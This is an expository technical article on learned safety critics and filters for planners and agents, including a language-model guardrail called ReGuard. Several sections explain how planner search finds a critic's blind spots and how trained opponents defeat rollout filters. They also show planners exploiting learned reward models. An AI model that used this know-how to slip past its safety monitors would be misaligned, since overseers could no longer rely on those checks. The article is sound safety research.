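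The argument holds only if five assumptions are all true. The critic must be exact in every state the planner can reach, and the filter must check every action. The recovery policy must take the safest action, and the critic must account for everything that could happen next, including gusts of wind. The safety signal must cover every harm that matters.

Discounting makes the argument fail even if the critic makes no errors. A filter with an effective horizon of 8 steps lets the car cross a line from which it would crash 15 steps later. A planner that looks 15 steps ahead could predict that crash, but would avoid it only if its own reward penalized crashes. The argument also fails if the filter's threshold for failure probability is above zero, because a planner can take many small permitted risks in a row.

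### When a filter costs the task nothing

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a perfect filter does not reduce what the task policy can achieve. They call a filter perfect if it never returns an action that could take the system out of the set of recoverable states, and never changes an action that is certain to keep the system inside it.

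With such a filter, training stays safe whichever learning algorithm produces the task policy. An algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one. If a task policy's reward is within a small margin of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together are within the same margin of the best policy that never violates the constraint.

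The last result holds because the filtered environment contains every safe behaviour and no unsafe ones. The task policy can therefore treat the filter as part of the environment and maximise reward. But the result compares it only with the best safe policy, and a policy that is allowed to crash may earn more. The theorem also does not cover an overcautious filter, because such a filter removes some safe behaviours.

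The proof assumes that training starts in recoverable states, the environment's rules stay fixed, and a perfect filter exists. Oh and colleagues then tested learned filters on a simulated car in two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. One filter used a learned critic, and the other used rollouts that had to end with the car safely stopped.

Over five random seeds per task, the rollout filter allowed no violations. The critic-based filter allowed some, but fewer than an unfiltered learner or an algorithm with a cost limit. Oh and colleagues attribute its violations to the network's approximation error. Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the final reward of those two methods. In these tests, the learned critic preserved the task performance that the theorem guarantees, but not the complete safety.

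### What selection does to a learned critic

Suppose a critic misses 1% of unsafe plans and its errors are independent. If a planner considers 100 unsafe plans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 unsafe plans, the chance is over 99%.

An unsafe plan that passes the critic does harm only if the planner chooses it. Suppose the planner considers 900 safe plans and 100 unsafe ones, and each unsafe plan has an independent 1% chance of passing. On average, one unsafe plan then competes with the 900 safe ones. If reward is unrelated to danger, the planner chooses an unsafe plan in about 0.1% of searches. If every unsafe plan has a higher reward than every safe one, perhaps because it takes a shortcut, the planner chooses an unsafe plan in 63% of searches. Selection therefore matters most when unsafe plans have higher rewards, which is also when the filter is needed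 most.

In practice, a critic's errors are correlated, because a neural network gives similar values to similar states. If the critic misses one unsafe plan, it will probably miss slight variations of it too. In the extreme case, all 100 unsafe plans are near-copies that pass or fail together, and the chance that any of them passes is only 1%. If they fall into 20 groups of near-copies, the chance is 18%. Correlated errors therefore reduce the risk within a single search, compared with independent errors.

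A critic's blind spots become a bigger problem over a longer period. In a situation that the critic misjudges, nearly every version of the dangerous plan passes, so searching or checking again gives the same wrong answer. If 1% of situations contain a blind spot, a system has a 63% chance of meeting at least one in 100 different situations. A planner that learns from experience may also return to those situations, because its plans there keep earning high rewards. The miss rate on the plans it chooses can then be far higher than the 1% that a test on typical plans would show.

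### Measurements of the selection effect

Researchers have studied this problem mainly for rewards and world models. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used the term "planner overfitting" for behaviour that planning has tuned to a model's errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) counts a model as safe if it never reverses the true order of two policies. A critic could meet a similar standard by ranking every plan correctly, yet still fail as a filter because it scores dangerous plans just below the veto threshold.

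*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) found that when a planner searched harder for plans that a learned reward function scored highly, the true reward fell on every task except opening a window. It fell fastest when the reward function was trained on only 300 human labels. When the planner used the true reward function instead, harder search maintained or improved the result on every task but one.

The losses took two forms. When the robot had to open a drawer, the learned score rose sharply as the true reward fell, which suggests the planner was finding states the scorer overrated. In other cases, the score of the executed behaviour also fell. According to the paper, the chosen plans looked good at planning time but did not perform as well once the planner revised them along the way. The usual checks, which test a scorer on data held out from training, did not predict these losses.

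In the window task, search helped even though most states already lay outside the labelled data without search, so unfamiliar states alone did not cause the problem.

Some evidence also suggests that planners exploit a model to similar degrees. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted return of each executed plan with the return that followed. The predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 at a planning horizon of 10 steps, depending on the planner, and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. According to the paper, such overestimates are expected from the way its value function is trained, and there is no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimiser exploits the model more than random sampling does.

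However, all of those planners chose the plans with the best predictions, so the comparison cannot show how much this selection inflates predictions in general. Both experiments also concern rewards rather than safety. In principle, selection can also make a safety critic's predictions too optimistic, but the critic's threshold and recovery policy could make the effect larger or smaller.

### Harms outside the labels

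A critic predicts only the violations in its training signal. For any other harm, the label c is 0 at every recorded step, so the failure-probability equation reduces to Q = γ · E[Q′]. When γ is below 1, the only bounded solution is Q = 0. Setting γ to 1 does not help, because the records still contain no labeled violation that could raise the estimate.

Suppose each sharp turn slightly wears out a warehouse robot's motor, and the robot's critic has learned only from collisions in 500-step runs. The critic rates every sharp turn that avoids a collision as safe, even if the motor will fail under a heavy load after 100,000 such turns. The critic could learn to predict excessive wear if the designer added wear to the robot's state and labeled too much of it as a violation, but someone would first have to think of the problem and find a way to measure wear.

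A planner makes the omission more serious because, if sharp turns save time, it will use them as often as it can, and vetoing collisions will not prevent this. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of risks and defences, says that leaving a hazard out of the reward, cost or constraint is a specification error. It concludes that a plan can satisfy the model's own cost condition and still be unsafe, because the model may have mispredicted the cost or the condition may have left out a relevant harm.

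### Retraining on the planner's own behaviour

One remedy is to record what happens when the planner acts, add its mistakes to the training data and retrain the critic. Recovery RL already updates its critic this way during the task. The new data comes from states the planner actually visits, so retraining can correct errors that a test on ordinary behaviour would miss.

Retraining also leaves the planner free to search for the remaining errors. Suppose each round halves the miss rate. After three rounds, the chance that at least one of 100 unsafe plans passes falls from 63% to 12%, again assuming independent errors. If the planner then considers 1,000 unsafe plans, the chance rises to 71%. Each mistake must also happen at least once, in simulation or in reality, before the critic can learn from it.

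*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) tries to prevent mistakes during learning by starting from a policy known to be safe. Its method, SOOPER, plans optimistically inside a learned model but deliberately overestimates the safety cost that would follow a switch to the safe policy. The safe policy takes over when the cost so far plus this estimate would exceed a budget. As new data improve the model, the estimate becomes less cautious and the agent can explore further.

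The paper proves that this design keeps the agent's expected cost within its safety budget in every episode, though individual runs may still exceed it. The proof requires the high estimate to be above the real cost, including in the states the planner selects.

### Checking with simulated rollouts

Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) combined a rollout check with a learned opponent in *Gameplay Filters*. They first trained a recovery policy and the opponent against each other in a simulator. The opponent tried to make a four-legged robot fall by pushing it with forces of up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms.

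At run time, the filter runs one simulation in which the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the recovery policy while the opponent pushes it. The filter accepts the action only if the robot reaches a stable stance within a set number of steps without falling. One simulation is enough in principle, because a recovery policy that withstands the worst opponent also withstands every weaker one.

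Nguyen and colleagues compared this filter with one that used only the critic's value, on a physical robot with a 36-dimensional state. In one test people tugged the robot, and in the other it crossed rough ground it had not encountered in training.

| Measure | Gameplay filter | Critic-only filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tugging: runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugging: tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
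| Rough ground: runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

On rough ground, the critic-only filter did not reduce falls, and successful runs took twice as long as without a filter. The gameplay filter prevented all falls, but its runs took two and a half times as long as unfiltered ones. With ten runs per condition, the gap between 7 and 4 in the tugging test could easily be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that they could not repeat identical conditions for each method.

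Much of the benefit came from the end condition. In simulation, the gameplay filter allowed no falls even when it looked only 10 steps ahead. A version that required only that no fall occur within the rollout led to more falls than the unfiltered task policy when its horizon was short.

In a further simulation, Nguyen and colleagues came closer to measuring selection against a filter. They trained new opponents to exploit each filter's weaknesses, then ran 1,000 games for each pairing. The figures are the shares of games without a fall.

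| Opponent | Gameplay filter | Critic-only filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random forces | 84% | 86% |
| Random forces at the permitted extremes | 89% | 86% |
| Trained against the critic-only filter | 45% | 44% |
| Trained against the gameplay filter | 3% | 10% |

Tests with random forces did not show how badly both filters would do against a trained opponent. The gameplay filter had the lowest figure in the table, but the opponent that produced it was nearly as effective against the critic-only filter. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that training against the more robust filter produced a stronger opponent. The critic-only filter therefore probably scored 44% because its opponent was weaker, not because the filter was stronger.

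The percentages do not carry over directly to a planner, because these opponents chose the forces on the robot rather than its actions. Some falls may also have been unavoidable under any policy. Still, the experiment shows that a rollout check can fail badly under optimisation. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the learned opponent may not find the true worst case, so the filter can accept an action that ends in a fall. They advise against relying on the method alone where a failure would be catastrophic.

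A rollout also needs a good model. The gameplay filter used a physics engine and the manufacturer's description of the robot. With a learned world model, the simulation can contain the same errors as the critic.

### Verifying a learned value on sampled states

Statistical verification tests the critic and recovery policy before use. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw N random states from the region that the critic calls safe. They simulate the learned recovery policy from each one and count the number of failures, k. They then choose a fraction ε that satisfies

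Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i states out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if a fraction ε of the region were unsafe. When this probability is at most β, we can conclude with confidence 1 − β that the unsafe fraction is at most ε.

Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶, which makes an unlucky sample practically impossible. About 368,000 simulations without a failure are then enough to certify that at most 0.01% of the region is unsafe. They ran 3,684,118 simulations on a problem with three vehicles and nine state dimensions. Accepting a safety level of 99.974% instead of 99.999% let them certify a region about 45% larger.

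The method can also expose a poor critic. For a simulated rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, no part of the original safe region reached 99.99%. Lin and Bansal retrained the network on simulated outcomes and could then certify a sizeable region.

The guarantee applies to states drawn in the same way as the test states, but a planner does not choose states at random. The induction for an exact critic also requires every accepted state to be recoverable. If 0.01% of the region is unsafe and a planner's search covers 10,000 independent random states in it, the chance that at least one is unsafe is again 63%. A planner whose objective rewards danger may then choose that state.

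An engineer could draw the test states from the planner's own behaviour instead. That would give a bound for this planner, but a stronger planner might visit different states and would need a new test. Lin and Bansal's examples also contain no worst-case disturbances, which they leave to future work.

### Safety critics for language-model agents

Language-model agents produce text that can trigger actions, such as purchases or steering commands. Most guardrails for them classify the text and refuse anything that looks harmful. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that refusal is not always safe, for example when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. They trained a guardrail called ReGuard with a reachability critic and a recovery policy.

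ReGuard is a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, trained using the discounted reachability equation with a safety signal from the simulated outcome. It reads a text description of the situation. In a driving task, where the agent chooses among three steering commands at each step, the safety signal depends on the distance to obstacles and the edge of the road.

Pandya and colleagues first let each system drive by itself. The table also includes a controller with direct access to the simulator's true state and a model trained on another language model's judgement of each action.

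| System in control | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on outcomes made a small model much better at this task than general-purpose models not trained for it. The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may be different for current ones.

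ReGuard's critic was less reliable than its driving. It accepted 99% of the actions from which the recovery policy could keep the car safe, but flagged only 56% of those from which recovery failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the critic overestimates what the recovery policy can do. If the critic missed 44% of unsafe plans and its errors were independent, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of five unsafe plans would pass.

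The researchers then used the same guardrail, without retraining, to filter three language models of different sizes. It gave the highest rate of safe arrivals for all three, as expected of a critic that assumes the safest later actions.

A version of LlamaGuard, a text-classification guardrail, was also trained to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. Pairing it with separate recovery policies did not substantially improve the success rate. One of those policies had reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but it helped little as a fallback because the LlamaGuard monitor, which looked only one step ahead, activated it too late.

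In a shopping task, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o, while the untrained small Llama models succeeded from four or five. Eight cases are too few for a precise comparison. The safety signal was the cart total minus the budget, so a cart of the wrong items would count as safe if it was under budget.

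A third task tested whether ReGuard could help a human driver by giving advice, with a language model playing the driver. ReGuard gave written advice when the critic rated the driver's intended action unsafe, which happened at 62.1% of the steps. The share of failed drives fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the simulated driver followed only advice that seemed urgent, the share fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard received the correct steering action in its prompt, so the test mainly measured how well it could phrase the advice.

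The experiments don't test the selection effect for language-model agents, because none of these agents had learned or searched for plans that ReGuard would misjudge. The method also works for one fixed definition of safety and needs a simulator that reliably reports harm. Pandya and colleagues could compute a collision or a cart total exactly, but they consider such simulators an open problem for many of the tasks people give agents.
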